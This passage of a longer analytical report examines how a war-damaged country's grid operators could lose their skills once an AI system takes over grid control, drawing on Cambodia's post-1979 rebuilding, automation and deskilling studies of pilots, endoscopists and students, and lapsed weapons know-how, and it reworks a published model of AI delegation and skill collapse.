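The result from physics is harder to apply to grid operation. A few exceptional researchers, or even one, can account for much of a physics department's output. A grid company needs many competent operators who follow the same procedures, so it can train replacements with a standard course. Fifty years is therefore probably far too long an estimate for a control room. The part of the result about hiring seems to apply more widely. If the best shift supervisors have gone, the company has nobody to judge applicants well or to pass on tacit knowledge,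 the know-how people learn by doing and never fully write down.

### Cambodia after 1979

Cambodia came close to losing all its experts under the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled from April 1975 to January 1979. The Khmer Rouge emptied the cities, closed the schools and caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million people, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population, by execution, starvation, disease and overwork. Educated people were in special danger. By commonly repeated estimates, Cambodia had about 500 doctors before the Khmer Rouge took power and about 50 in 1979. The estimates are rough, and some of the missing doctors had escaped abroad.

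Vietnam invaded, removed the Khmer Rouge and installed a new government with very few trained officials. Evan Gottesman's history *Cambodia After the Khmer Rouge* (2003) describes how Vietnamese advisers worked alongside Cambodian officials in the ministries and provinces and shaped many of the decisions the Cambodians formally made. Vietnamese doctors taught at the medical faculty in Phnom Penh when it reopened, and Soviet lecturers staffed the technical institute. The schools took almost anyone who could read, and a slogan of the period was that those who knew more should teach those who knew less.

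Cambodia's reliance on Vietnam ended after about a decade. Vietnam cut its advisers during the 1980s as Cambodians took over their work, and it withdrew its last troops in September 1989. It left when it did in large part because it was poor, many countries had isolated it over the occupation, and its Soviet aid was shrinking. Cambodia was still short of specialists, and after the peace agreement of 1991 UN staff, charities and Western aid programmes filled many of the gaps. France took over support for the technical institute in 1993. Cambodia therefore stopped relying on Vietnamese experts several years before it could do without foreign experts.

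This history suggests that a society can recover from losing nearly all its specialists. Cambodia rebuilt a medical profession and a civil service from a tiny base, though only after years of poor service. But reliance on an AI system would be easier to prolong than reliance on the Vietnamese advisers was. The advisers cost their own government money and had homes to go back to. Many Cambodians also resented Vietnamese influence, which gave their leaders a reason to end it. A company that supplies an AI system earns money for as long as the customer keeps using it, and the public may feel no resentment if services keep running.

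The advisers also trained their own replacements. An AI system could do this too, and might do it well, since it can tutor thousands of students at once. Whether it does depends on what the government asks of it, and a ministry that buys a system to run the grid may never think to ask it to train operators.

### An illustrative calculation of retraining time

Cambodia's example suggests that the speed of recovery depends heavily on how many people are left to teach. The simple calculation below uses hypothetical figures to show why.

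Suppose a country has 1,000 specialists in grid operation before a war. A tenth of whatever number it has at any time work as teachers, each teacher graduates one new specialist a year, and 4 per cent of all specialists leave the profession each year. The number then grows by 10 per cent and shrinks by 4 per cent, so

specialists next year = specialists this year × 1.06

If the war leaves 600 specialists, the country needs about 9 years to get back to 1,000, compared with about 40 years if it leaves 100. With 100 specialists, only 10 people are teaching in the first year, and they produce 10 graduates while 4 specialists leave. The number of graduates stays small for a long time because there are so few teachers.

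Help from outside makes the greatest difference to the worst-hit country. If allies train an extra 100 people a year, recovery from 100 specialists takes about 7 years instead of 40. Other changes matter as well:

| Assumption | Years to 1,000 from 600 | Years to 1,000 from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth teach and 4 per cent leave each year | 9 | 40 |
| 8 per cent leave each year | 26 | 116 |
| A fifth teach | 3 | 16 |
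| Allies add 100 graduates a year | 3 | 7 |

If 10 per cent left each year, the number of specialists would never grow. Emigration after a war could therefore do more lasting damage than the deaths during it. A country that lost 400 specialists in the fighting but kept the rest would recover within a decade, whereas one that lost nobody in the fighting but then had 15 per cent leave every year would shrink steadily.

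The calculation leaves out several factors that would lengthen the recovery. New graduates are not as good as the veterans they replace, and teaching takes people away from a grid that already has too few operators. Young people may also avoid the profession if they expect AI to take over the work, which could leave teachers without students. Other omitted factors would shorten the recovery. One teacher can usually graduate more than one student a year, retired specialists can return to teach, and people can learn part of the job in months. At the Ukrainian air traffic training centre, the course that trains controllers to be instructors takes 10 working days, so a government that still has experienced staff can raise the number of teachers quickly.

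A 9-year wait is long but might be tolerable, especially if the existing staff can run the most important parts of the grid. A 40-year wait would outlast most of the governments that would have to fund the training. An AI system that can do the work now would look very attractive, and once the country has bought it, the case for training 10 people a year would be weak.

### Whether scarce labour brings lasting mechanisation

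Most economic research on how employers respond to a sudden loss of workers concerns farms. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) examines the American South after the Mississippi flood of 1927. Before the flood, landowners relied on the cheap labour of Black workers and had little reason to buy machinery. The flood drove many Black families out, and large numbers never came back. The paper compares the flooded counties with similar ones nearby that stayed dry.

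The flooded counties had a smaller Black population for decades afterwards. Their landowners gradually bought more machinery and farmed with more capital per worker than those in the dry counties. Many landowners in the flooded counties had tried to stop their workers from leaving, because the old system was profitable. But they did not return to it after the workers left, and the differences between the two groups of counties persisted.

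Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) found a much faster response in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*. At the end of 1964 the United States closed the bracero programme, which had brought in almost half a million seasonal farm workers from Mexico. The government hoped this would raise American farm workers' wages. Clemens, Lewis and Postel compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none, and found no measurable improvement in domestic workers' wages or employment.

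Instead, farmers changed how they farmed. A tomato-harvesting machine already existed, and within a few years California's growers went from hardly using it to harvesting nearly the whole crop with it. No good machine existed for crops such as asparagus and strawberries, and farmers in the affected states grew less of them.

Neither study concerns people who died in a war, and the missing workers did physical work that others could learn fairly quickly. The studies also do not show whether farmers would have given up the machines if the workers had returned, because the workers did not return in large numbers in either case. A demobilising army would test this better because it sends back many of the workers at once.

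In the best-known study of how military deaths affect work, the deaths led mainly to more women in paid work, rather than to machines. *The Missing Men* (Jörn Boehnke and Victor Gay, 2022) compares parts of France that lost very different shares of their men in the First World War, which killed about 1.3 million French soldiers. More women took paid work in the hardest-hit areas, and the difference lasted throughout the interwar years. The paper attributes most of this to women who needed an income, such as widows and women with less chance of marrying, and less of it to employers looking for replacements.

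Ukraine has also brought women into jobs that men had done. It suspended rules that had kept women out of underground work, and some coal mines in the east have since hired them. A country can keep people running a service even if few of the original workers return, as long as someone can train their replacements. Training a miner's assistant is easier than training an engineer who plans how to restart a power grid.

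These studies suggest that an employer's response depends heavily on whether a machine can already do the missing workers' job. If a supplier sells an AI system that can plan switching safely, a grid company without operators will probably buy it and, judging by the flooded counties, may still be using it decades later. If no system is good enough, the company will have to ration power, borrow foreign crews or train whoever is available. This can change during a long war, because a system that could not do the work when the operators left may be able to do it by the time they come home.

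## How skills and manual procedures lapse while AI does the work

Operators who survive a war may return to the grid company to find an AI system doing their old job. If the company keeps them on only to watch the system, their ability to run the grid by hand will decay. Manual procedures lapse as well. A company that never switches by hand has little reason to pay for training in it, and nobody corrects the paper network diagrams because the AI system works from its own model of the grid. Licences expire if they depend on hours worked, as those of Ukraine's air traffic controllers do. New recruits learn to supervise the AI system and may never restore power to a district themselves.

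Skills and manual procedures can lapse in this way even in a country that has lost hardly any of its operators. This kind of loss is easier to stop than one caused by bombardment or conscription, because the people who know the work are still employed.

The classic account of this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants where a computer controls a continuous process and a person stands by. Designers automate such plants because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. The hardest of these is usually taking over when the automatic system fails.

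An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may have become inexperienced again. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong with the plant, which calls for more skill than usual.

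Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching can replace this practice, because people do not understand much of what they hear without it. Even a skilled operator needs time to catch up with the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to see how the process was behaving, but someone who has to take over from a failed computer does not get that time.

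Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the people supervising automated plants were former manual operators who could still draw on their old skills, but she saw no reason to expect those skills in the next generation. After a war, an early test of manual operation could therefore give a government false confidence. In the first few years, the people watching the AI system would be those who used to run the grid, so the test would probably go well. The same test 15 years later might fail badly, even if the equipment and written procedures had not changed.

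Bainbridge also concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely intervene. Operators of a very good AI system would get almost no practice, unlike those of a mediocre system that fails every week.

Operators may resist losing their skills. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present. However, her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it gives no rate at which skills fade. Researchers have since tried to measure the loss in experiments.

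### Pilots, doctors and students

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and their employers still expect them to take over from it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, with some of the automation switched off for parts of the flight. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours each. All had trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments, but only two still practised, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off.

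The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. On arrival at the airport, for example, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot on, and in 7 of 48 with neither aid. The difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking. In one part of the test they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill none of them still practised. They missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. When they flew by hand along a route the computer had worked out, their altitude errors on arrival averaged less than 1,000 feet. They also had difficulty recognising failed instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the automatic warnings.

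About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when they flew with neither aid. Pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was flying. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing.

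For the grid, this suggests that operators would remember how to open a breaker long after they had forgotten how to work out which line would then overload. A drill in which crews practise opening breakers could therefore miss most of the loss. The study had only 16 volunteers and no comparison group of pilots who had flown by hand throughout their careers, so it cannot show that automation caused the weakness. It also did not test how quickly the pilots would recover with retraining. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, people learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying altogether. After four months, their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly, while their hand skills held up well.

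Evidence about AI itself is newer and comes largely from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

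The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The true fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas they found per examination hardly changed, but these growths were rare enough that a modest change would have been hard to detect.

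AI may not fully explain why such experienced doctors lost a fifth of their detection rate in only three months. The patients in the later period were more often men and slightly younger. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the two groups probably remained. She also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Budzyń study.

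A Norwegian trial tested what happens after the AI system has gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori worked on the Polish study too. The trial counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

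| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may have affected the Polish doctors only temporarily. Those doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped, so they could have lost any habit of waiting for the machine to point something out.

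That result is encouraging for relearning, but it is not conclusive. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group had also gained about a year and a half of practice since the start, which could have masked a loss. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* points out that testing people after AI is removed shows what they can do now, but not what they could have done if they had never used it. The experienced doctors had not measurably benefited from the AI system, so they may never have come to rely on it.

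In both studies, the doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, with or without AI marks on the screen. If AI ran a power grid, its human operators would lose that practice too. The Polish result could therefore understate how much skill control-room operators would lose, and the Norwegian result could overstate how easily they would recover it.

People who have not yet learned a skill face a different risk. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which secondary school students in Turkey practised mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. One group could use GPT Base, a chat program much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. Another could use GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead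 of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes.

During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127 per cent higher. The students then took an exam without help. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. Bastani and colleagues think the GPT Base students had used the program as a "crutch".

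The tutor avoided the harm, but its users learned no more than students with textbooks, even though they had done far better during practice. An employer who judged either group by its work with the AI system would badly overrate what its members could do alone. The experiment covered only part of a school course and did not test whether the GPT Base students later caught up. School mathematics is also very different from control-room work, but a trainee who asks the AI system for every switching plan is relying on it in much the same way as those students did.

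AI can help beginners in some settings. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with an AI system later performed better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result. Still, a system that points out polyps may teach trainees what polyps look like, unlike one that gives students the answer to an equation and leaves them little to do.

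### When an organisation switches its automation off

Experiments rarely show how an organisation copes after withdrawing automation it has relied on for years, but Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied such a case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*. A firm stopped using software that had automated its fixed-asset accounting, which records the value of buildings and machines as they age. Staff who had relied on the software then found that their skills had eroded. The loss had caused them little trouble while the software was running, because it still produced the reports.

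The study also describes how the staff recovered, so the erosion was not permanent. Unlike a grid company, an accounting firm can delay a report, check the figures twice or ask another accountant, and its mistakes do not black out a hospital. The study covered only one firm, which used conventional automation software rather than AI.

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, cites the case in support of "capability debris", the loss of human judgement and expertise that persists after an organisation withdraws an AI system. He argues that organisations may be short of skilled staff, have lost tacit knowledge, and no longer trust people's decisions, although they often expect the old abilities to return by themselves. Lost confidence could matter even where the skills survive. For example, a shift supervisor who can still plan a switching sequence may not dare to carry it out without the AI system's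 approval.

Frimpong separates this from "procedural debris", meaning workflows still shaped by an AI system after it is withdrawn. A grid company might switch off its AI controller but keep forms, shift patterns and approval rules designed for a computer to choose which breaker to open. His paper is conceptual, and he acknowledges how little anyone knows about what happens after withdrawal. One of his two main examples is the recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after it had learned to mark down women. He notes that no independently verified account shows whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters made decisions.

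A manager can also mistake lost skill for proof that the AI system is working well. *Adaptive Complementarity* gives a hypothetical example in which people working with AI score 90 and people working alone score 80. Later the scores are 85 and 70. The advantage of using AI has grown from 10 points to 15, even though the assisted work got worse. A ministry that compared its AI-run grid with the results of manual drills might see the gap widen every year and cut the drills.

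### Recovering know-how after decades

Two American weapons programmes show what it takes to recover industrial know-how that has lapsed for much longer. In both cases it lapsed because production had stopped or nearly stopped, not because an AI system had taken over the work.

In 2022 the United States sent Ukraine large numbers of Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. By then the Pentagon had not bought new ones for about 18 years, according to Greg Hayes, who ran the parent company of the missile's manufacturer, Raytheon. He told investors that some components were no longer sold and that engineers would have to redesign electronics in the missile's seeker. Raytheon was still making a few Stingers for a foreign customer.

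In May 2022 the US Army ordered about 1,300 Stingers for $624.6 million, including work on the obsolete parts. Wes Kremer, then Raytheon's president, told Defense One in 2023 that the company had brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff how to build the missile. It had also taken old test equipment out of warehouses. The new missiles were not due for delivery until 2026.

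The retired workers were essential to this plan, and they would not have been available much later. A society that hands a job to AI after a war has a similar time limit. Its youngest fully trained operators might be 30 when the AI system takes over, so some of them could still teach for perhaps 40 years. Their thinking skills would fade far sooner, but retired operators would still be much better than none, even if they needed a refresher.

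Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. A plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee made it until the 1980s. When the United States needed more Fogbank to refurbish the warheads, it could no longer produce the material. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The problem delayed the refurbishment by at least a year, and the agency spent $69 million solving it.

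A 2009 account in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explains why Fogbank was so hard to remake. Engineers reconstructed the old process and followed it, but the new Fogbank was not good enough. They eventually discovered that the process needed an impurity in the old raw material that modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told anyone.

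Good manuals would have helped with Fogbank but would not have been enough. People found out what was missing only when they made the material again. A grid company could likewise have a restart procedure that everyone believes is complete. The procedure may have worked before the war only because an old power station happened to steady the voltage. The company would discover this when it tried the procedure after that station had gone.

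The United States recovered both abilities, which is evidence that such losses can be reversed. But it is rich, it wanted these weapons badly, and it had no ready substitute for them. Little of that would be true of a poor country whose AI system already runs its grid. Recovering manual operation would be easier in one respect, because a warhead component has to match the original very closely, while a grid company can develop any safe method of switching by hand.

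### Whether armed forces have dropped manual training

The US military is adopting AI quickly. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, published in January 2026, requires it to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set in law. In June a presidential memorandum repeated the deadline.

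In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. Maven drew on Claude, an Anthropic AI model that the Pentagon has since moved to withdraw. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

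These figures are not evidence that American officers have forgotten how to select targets. Thirty-eight days is short compared with the four months in the 1971 flying experiment, and many of the staff will have learned the work before Maven could do much of it. If Maven failed, they could probably keep selecting targets more slowly, as their predecessors did in 2003. But a commander who has planned a campaign around 1,000 targets a day may find the slower pace unacceptable. The armed forces could then depend on Maven even if their staff had lost none of their skills.

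It is uncertain whether any armed force has dropped manual training because of AI. Kane and Chaudhry do not describe a case. Armed forces publish little about what they remove from their courses, so a cut could go unnoticed for years. Stronger evidence would be a syllabus that dropped its manual training hours when the AI system arrived, or exercises in which staff tried and failed to work without it.

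The 30-day rule could encourage such cuts without anyone ordering them. Kane and Chaudhry note that generative models, unlike the narrower systems the Pentagon has used for years, change constantly. Staff who have to learn a new model every few months have less time to practise without one, and instructions written for the last model soon go out of date. But the rule could also keep older methods in use. Kane and Chaudhry warn that if the Pentagon deploys models before anyone has worked out how they fail, operators will learn to distrust them and will bypass them in the field.

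The US Navy once cut back training in a manual skill because a machine had made it seem unnecessary. For centuries, sailors had found their position by using a sextant to measure the height of the sun and stars above the horizon. Satellite navigation (GPS) is far more accurate and takes little effort. In 1998, the US Naval Academy announced that it would drop its celestial navigation course, which was known as one of the most demanding outside engineering.

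In 2015 the academy brought the subject back, because officers worried that an enemy could jam or hack GPS and leave ships without a backup. No disaster had prompted the change, and after only 17 years the academy had little trouble finding instructors. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since its students needed it to pass the Coast Guard's licence exam.

The Navy's restored teaching gave the first students about three hours of class time. That is enough to explain how a sextant works, but probably not to teach someone to fix a ship's position reliably on a rolling deck. The Navy gave up only those few hours to restore this backup, because GPS kept doing the everyday work. Grid operators, by contrast, could get real practice only by taking some of the switching back from the AI system.

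## When delegation and lost skill reinforce each other

An operator who rarely switches the grid by hand gets worse at it, and a company whose operators are getting worse has a reason to give the AI system more of the switching. A modest loss of skill during a war could therefore keep growing after it. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe this feedback loop with two equations. They conclude that people can lose a skill almost completely once AI is good enough, and the equations do lead to collapse from some starting points. But skill in the model returns fairly quickly once people stop using the AI, so the equations do not support the paper's further claim that people then have no realistic way back.

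### The two equations

The model follows two quantities over time. Human capability, *H*, is the skill people still have, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). Delegation, *D*, is the share of tasks they hand to AI, also from 0 to 1. The speed at which skill changes is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign is learning:

- α (alpha) sets how fast people learn.
- (1 − D) is the share of the work they still do themselves, so learning stops if they hand over everything.
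- (H + ε) makes learning faster where people already know something, since they have skills to build on.
- (1 − H) slows learning as people approach full competence.
- ε (epsilon) is a small number, normally 0.01, that lets people start learning again from almost nothing, for instance through schooling.

The part after the minus sign represents forgetting. β (beta) sets how fast people forget, and they forget faster when they have more skill to lose and when they delegate more.

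The second equation gives the speed at which delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

*K* is the capability of the AI, on the same scale as *H*. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K − H is positive) and take work back when it is worse. γ (gamma) sets how strongly they react to the difference. δ (delta) is social pressure, which leads people to delegate because others do. The factors D and (1 − D) keep delegation between 0 and 1, and make it change slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody uses the AI.

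In their main simulations, Park and colleagues set α at 0.05 and β at 0.03 per step. With these values, grid operators with a skill of 0.8 who hand over a tenth of their work would gain about 0.005 in skill in the next step, while those who hand over half would lose about 0.008. The steps have no fixed length in days or years.

A single measure of skill, *H*, cannot show one skill falling while another rises. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* points out that delegation can have this effect, reducing people's practice at a task while they get better at supervising it. Park and colleagues tried a version with two skills, in which people spend the time that AI saves them on the other skill. People's total capability rose modestly while the AI could do only one of the tasks, but both skills collapsed once it could do both.

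The model also doesn't include deaths, conscription or emigration, so it can represent a war only as a sudden change in *H*, *D* or *K*.

### Two stable states and the threshold near 0.85

If *K* is below 1, the model has two stable states, meaning states it returns to after a small disturbance. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the other, they have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). The starting levels of skill and delegation determine which state the model reaches, so two countries with the same AI system could end up in opposite states because one started with fewer skilled people.

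The state of full skill stops being stable when *K* reaches 1, because the AI then matches the best people and even perfect skill would give them no reason to take work back. Above that level, the equations lead to complete dependence wherever people start, as long as they delegate some work, and a war would only hasten that outcome. War can change the final outcome only while the best human crews are still better than the AI.

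The threshold of about 0.85 comes from a simulation and not directly from the equations. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with some random variation, and repeated this 50 times for each level of AI capability. At the end, people's average skill was:

| AI capability (*K*) | Average human skill (*H*) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

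They call this the "enrichment paradox", after an ecological result in which a richer food supply makes predator and prey populations unstable. In their model, better AI can leave people much less capable. The steepest drop stayed between 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other settings.

Park and colleagues attribute the drop below 1 to chance, since random variation can push some people across the boundary between the two states. The starting point probably matters too. The simulated people begin with an average skill of 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step. When Park and colleagues started the equations at a skill of 0.95 and almost no delegation, skill stayed near 1 for every *K* below 1. The figure of 0.85 therefore depends on people's starting skill as well as on the AI. A society with highly skilled people could safely use an AI system that would lead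 to collapse in a society that had just lost many of them.

*K* is also hard to estimate for a real system. Park and colleagues divide an AI model's score by an expert's on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, and cap the result at 1. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025, and newer models would presumably be at or near the maximum. They treat these figures as upper bounds because the tests may overstate AI's ability. Even an upper bound is of little use to a grid company, since a model that passes a medical exam may be poor at restoring power to a blacked-out district.

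### When the AI keeps failing

People in the model keep more of their skill when the AI is sometimes unavailable, because they have to practise by doing the work themselves during outages. With *K* at 0.9 and an AI that never fails, average skill ended at 0.127. It ended at 0.208 when the AI was unavailable 12 per cent of the time and at 0.346, or 2.7 times the level with no outages, when it was unavailable 25 per cent of the time.

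A skill of 0.346 is still poor. Park and colleagues set the threshold for collapse at 0.3 in the same simulations, and skill was below it even when the AI failed a fifth of the time. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In runs at the same *K* described in their supplement, skill settled near 0.35 with outages 5 per cent of the time and near 0.60 with outages 15 per cent of the time, far higher than in the main results. The direction of the effect is more convincing because it depends only on the assumption that practice preserves skill.

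The model also leaves out the harm that outages cause. On a real grid, an AI system that fails when operators have only a third of their old skill could leave a city without power for hours. Wartime jamming might keep crews in practice by cutting off the AI system, but it would also cause blackouts for the public.

### Adding a war to the model

The example below adds a war to the equations of Park and colleagues, who do not model one. It uses hypothetical figures to show what kind of shock would start the loop.

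Suppose an AI system with a *K* of 0.8 can run a grid well, though not as well as the best crews. Suppose also that social pressure (δ) is zero, so the company delegates more only if the AI is better than its operators. Before the war the operators have a skill of 0.9, so delegation shrinks. The war then kills some operators and sends others to the front or abroad, which cuts the company's skill to 0.6. The AI has not improved, but it is now better than the remaining operators, so delegation grows.

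Skill does not necessarily fall any further at this point. The remaining operators are still learning, and whether they learn faster than they forget depends on how much of the work they do. If the AI system has a tenth of the work, the equation gives

learning = α × 0.61 × 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 0.22α

forgetting = β × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06β

Skill then falls only if β is more than about 3.7 times α. If the AI system does nine-tenths of the work, learning drops to about 0.024α and forgetting rises to 0.54β, so skill falls if β is more than about 0.045 times α. In Park and colleagues' main simulations, β is 0.6 times α. At that ratio, a depleted crew gains skill if it still does most of the switching and loses skill if it does little of it.

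Delegation does not stand still, however. With their rates for learning, forgetting and adoption (a γ of 0.5), the outcome depends on where the war leaves the company:

| Skill after the war | Delegation after the war | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Skill passes 0.8 after about 20 steps, and delegation then shrinks |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | Skill rises to about 0.70 by step 23, then falls towards zero |
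| 0.9 | 0.9 | Skill drops below 0.8 within 5 steps and keeps falling |

A company whose skill falls to 0.7 recovers without help, but one whose skill falls to 0.6 does not. At 0.6 the operators improve for a while, but the AI system remains more skilled than they are, so the company keeps giving it more work. Once the AI system does about a third of the switching, the operators start to forget faster than they learn. Anyone who tested them during the first 20 steps would see steady progress and might conclude that the company needed no help.

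The company in the last row lost no staff, but it handed nine-tenths of the switching to the AI system as an emergency measure. Its operators stopped being better than the system before the company had taken much of the work back. In this example, a jump in delegation is at least as dangerous as a loss of staff.

These results depend on the example's settings. If power cuts and jamming also lowered the AI system's capability to 0.6, delegation would stop growing and the depleted crew would recover. With social pressure added at δ = 0.5, the value Park and colleagues use, delegation would grow even with operators' capability at 0.9 if the AI system already had more than a tenth of the work. The example doesn't show how likely any of this is, since nobody has measured these rates for a power grid.

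### How quickly skill returns without the AI

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They give the recovery time as roughly 1/(αε), which is 2,000 steps when α is 0.05 and ε is 0.01.

That estimate takes the speed of learning when skill is zero and assumes that it never increases. In their equation, learning speeds up as soon as people know something. It is already about ten times as fast at a skill of 0.1 as at zero. If people stop using the AI completely, so that *D* is 0, the equation has an exact solution. The time from a skill of H₀ to a skill of H₁ is

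time = 1/(α(1 + ε)) × ln[(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) / ((H₀ + ε)(1 − H₁))]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the time needed to get back to 0.8, the level at which people would again match the AI system in the example. Its last column uses the much slower learning rate that Park and colleagues estimated from school tests, and assumes that this rate is per year.

| Starting skill | Time to reach 0.8 | Steps if α = 0.05 | Years if α = 0.013 |
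|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.8/α | 97 | 370 |
| 0.3 | 2.2/α | 44 | 170 |
| 0.6 | 1.0/α | 19 | 74 |
| Park and colleagues' 1/(αε) | 100/α | 2,000 | 7,700 |

Recovery from almost nothing therefore takes about a twentieth of the time they state. One of their own tests supports this. When they varied ε, recovery times ranged from 28.0 steps, when people retain a good deal of half-remembered skill, to 77.8 steps, when an institution has lost nearly everything. The formula gives almost exactly these figures for a recovery from 0.01 to 0.5 with α at 0.05, but their supplement gives 2,000 steps for nearly the same recovery.

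They also write that once capability is near zero, even removing the AI completely cannot restore it. That is true only if ε is zero and nobody has any skill left. With ε at zero and a starting skill of 0.02, skill in the equation still recovers to 0.8 in about 5.3/α.

Even with the correct formula, a recovery from almost nothing takes centuries if α is 0.013. That figure comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that usually runs every three years. Park and colleagues do not state the figure's time unit, but years are the most likely. Their forgetting rate in the same analysis is 0.004, so a country with a score of 500 could lose at most about 2 points per unit of time. The average score fell by 28 points in 19 years, and a three-year unit would allow a fall of only about 13 points over the same period.

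The annual rate of 0.013 describes how slowly a country's average score changes. It cannot describe how fast people learn, because at that rate someone who started with no mathematics would need about 400 years to reach the level of the average 15-year-old in 2003. So it doesn't measure how long it takes to train a grid operator.

The school-test rates also do not support the claim that recovering from a decade of delegation would take centuries. With a forgetting rate of 0.004 a year, a society that delegated everything for ten years would lose only about 4 per cent of its skill. If its skill started at 0.8, it would need about 14 years to regain the loss. Getting a recovery time of centuries requires combining fast forgetting from one source with slow learning from another.

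Training times are a better guide. A beginner at Ukraine's air traffic training centre needs at most about two years before working in a real tower. If those two years take a person from 0.02 to 0.8, α is about 2.4 a year, and someone who had slipped to 0.6 would need about five months to return to 0.8. A whole country with few teachers could take much longer, though not centuries. In the staffing example, recovery took between 9 and 40 years.

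In the model, the loss lasts mainly because people keep using the AI. Without social pressure, they delegate less only when they are better than the AI, and they don't become better without practice. The model doesn't include a government that withdraws the system anyway. If a government did so, people's skill would start to return at once, but the service would be worse until they caught up. *Adaptive Complementarity* likewise argues that an organisation can change how much it delegates faster than it can restore the skills that delegation has changed. Much of the harm from withdrawal comes from how long that recovery takes.

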